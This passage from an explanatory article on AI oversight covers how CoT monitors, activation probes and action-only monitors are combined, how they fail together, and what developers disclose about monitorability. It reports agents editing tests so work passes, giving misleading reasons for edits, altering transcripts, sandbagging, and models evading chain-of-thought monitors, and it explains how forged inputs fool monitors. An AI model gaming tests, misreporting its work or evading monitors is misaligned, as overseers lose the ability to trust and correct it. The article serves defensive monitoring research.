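| Suspicious | Harmless | Quiet | The agent considered changing the test, then repaired the function | Whether a later step changes the test |
| Harmless | Suspicious | Quiet | The test was wrong, or the agent talked itself into believing so | The calendar rule |
| Harmless | Suspicious | Alarm | The agent gave a misleading reason for the edit | The edit and the final report, before anyone accepts them |
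| Harmless | Harmless | Alarm | The agent did something the text monitors missed, or the probe is wrong | The function, on dates the agent never saw |
| Suspicious | Suspicious | Quiet | The agent cheated openly because it thought the user allowed it to change tests | The user's instructions |

These patterns are only clues, because a mistake by one monitor can also produce each of them. In the earlier example, most episodes that only one monitor flagged were harmless. Rerunning the step can provide more evidence. If the agent's chain of thought was suspicious but it repaired the function, and it then edits the test in 40 of 100 reruns, the original episode is more worrying than its harmless action suggested.

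*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open models misleading hints and compared their reasoning with their final answers. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer did not mention it. The paper proposes flagging any such divergence. This rule would need to be narrower for an agent, since every final report leaves out most of the reasoning. A sensible version would flag a report that omits an edit to a test but not one that omits a failed search for the bug.

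In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Comparing the two texts would not reveal the hint's influence in these cases, which is the paper's argument for also monitoring activations.

Disagreement can also show that the monitors are unreliable, even when nobody knows which episodes were bad. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops alarms based on this idea. In the simplest case, two monitors give yes-or-no verdicts, so each disagreement means exactly one is wrong. If they disagree *D* times, at least one has made at least *D*/2 mistakes.

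In the example with independent mistakes, the monitors disagree about 234 of the 10,000 episodes, so at least one has made 117 or more mistakes. The true numbers are 119 for the text monitor and 129 for the probe. A developer who saw *D* jump after a model update would know, without labelling any episodes, that something had changed. The method doesn't detect episodes that both monitors get wrong.

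### Monitors that fail together

Monitors are most likely to be wrong together when they depend on the same evidence. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this with monitors that approve or block payments. Twelve small language models each checked a payment against one of three independent records, such as the invoice or the company's list of suppliers. Every method that reliably got a monitor to approve a fraud worked through one of those records and affected only the monitors that read it. Three different models reading the same forged invoice therefore gave little more protection than one.

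Zanolini compared two rules for combining the monitors' verdicts. The first rule approved a payment when enough monitors did. The second required approval from monitors that had read at least two different records. On new data and at equal safety, the first rule blocked 7.4% of correct payments and the second blocked 0.9%.

There is a limit to what any rule can do. Let *A* be a set of monitors that can all wrongly approve a bad action, *R* a set that can all wrongly block a good one, and *M* the set of all the monitors. A rule that is never wrong in either direction requires

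$$A \cup R \neq M$$

for every such pair of sets. Suppose the coding agent has four monitors. A false entry in the transcript makes the CoT monitor and the action-only monitor approve a bad edit, while the other two object. On another day, an unusual project makes those other two object to a good edit, while the CoT monitor and the action-only monitor approve it. The four verdicts are the same on both days, so no rule can give the right answer both times.

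Zanolini's twelve language models failed this test in the worst case, because under one attack only the readers of a single record still approved correct payments. Adding a simple program that compares the fields in the records, and that persuasive text cannot influence, allowed the system to pass the test for the attacks in the study. The experiments concerned payments, where the facts are easy to check, and none of the monitors read an agent's reasoning.

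For the coding agent, the CoT monitor and the action-only monitor both depend on the transcript. This is a weakness, because METR found that agents at OpenAI had altered some transcripts. A probe that runs while the agent works doesn't depend on the saved transcript, and neither does running the finished function against a protected copy of the test. The protected test is the closest equivalent to Zanolini's simple program, since no rationale can change its result.

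The probe and the CoT monitor can both still miss a bad edit that the agent believes is right. Only checking the code or the calendar rule would reveal the mistake.

Monitors can also share a flaw that makes a combination of them look better in testing than it is. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues examined detectors of models that deliberately underperform. One detector caught 89% of cases when the honest and dishonest answers came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to tell the models apart. They also found that a text monitor tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious. If all the dishonest runs in a test share an irrelevant feature, several monitors might detect that feature and appear to confirm one another.

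### Keeping a signal out of training

Training against a monitor can teach an agent to satisfy that monitor without behaving better, so a developer needs at least one monitor that doesn't affect the reward. Cundy and Gleave note that developers don't usually use lie detectors in training, partly because they worry that doing so would make the detectors less reliable.

A monitor left out of training helps the developer interpret a fall in alarms from the monitor used in training. Suppose that, before training, a CoT monitor flags 5% of the coding agent's runs and a probe flags 4%. The developer then penalises the agent when the CoT monitor fires, and that monitor's rate falls to 0.5%. If the probe's rate falls by a similar proportion, the agent has probably stopped cheating in many of those runs. If the probe still flags 4%, the agent may have changed only how it writes.

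Combining two monitors works best when they read different evidence. A second chain-of-thought monitor built on another model would be a poor check, because both will probably classify reasoning that has become vague as harmless. Training also changes the activations a probe reads, so a probe that suddenly stops flagging anything needs to be retested on known lies before the developer treats the lack of flags as a good sign.

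A monitor can also lose its independence even if it is never used in the reward. If the developer trains twenty versions of the agent and releases the one that the probe flags least often, this selection favours versions that the probe fails to detect. Reserving one set of tests for the final decision, and using it rarely, limits this effect.

A reasonable division would be to reward the coding agent when its function works on dates the agent hasn't seen, and to use the chain of thought and the probe only for observation. Training would then put less pressure on the two signals that reveal most about the agent's intentions.

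### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge a combination of monitors only if the developer reports what each one contributes. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring must meet. The model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text must be readable, it must reflect the model's actual reasoning, a monitor must be able to use it to catch harmful behaviour, and monitoring it must improve on monitoring actions alone.

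To test the last condition, a developer runs the same monitor on the actions alone, the reasoning alone, and both together. The uplift is how much access to the reasoning improves the monitor. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fully report this comparison, though on different tasks and with different measures. They rated all three companies' disclosures on the other four conditions as partial.

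A small uplift from adding an agent's reasoning to what a monitor sees can be harmless or worrying. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of cases from actions alone and 85% when it also reads the reasoning, an uplift of 25 percentage points. For the next model, the uplift is 5 points. If the monitor now catches 80% from actions and 85% with both, the actions have become more revealing and the combined catch rate hasn't fallen. If it catches 60% and 65%, the reasoning has become nearly useless for monitoring. Developers therefore need to publish both catch rates as well as the difference between them.

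Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra is easier to monitor from its actions alone than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when monitors could see everything, the clearer actions did not make up for the less informative reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" across most output lengths.

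OpenAI also disclosed that models like Astra could evade its CoT monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade them, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released the model anyway, so disclosure alone may not lead developers to preserve monitorability.

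Catch rates also leave out coverage, the share of the agent's work that the monitors run on. A pair of monitors that catches 94% of bad episodes but runs on only half of the agent's work catches about 47% overall. Davies and Bearman set coverage aside but note that outside testing has found weaknesses in it, and the Hugging Face incident was partly a failure of coverage.

Independent evaluators would need access to the raw reasoning to verify these figures. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders this access, along with relevant details of the model's architecture. None of their five indicators covers what internal readings add to monitoring. A developer that relies on probes could report the equivalent comparison by giving its text monitors' catch rate with and without the probe, at the same number of false alarms.
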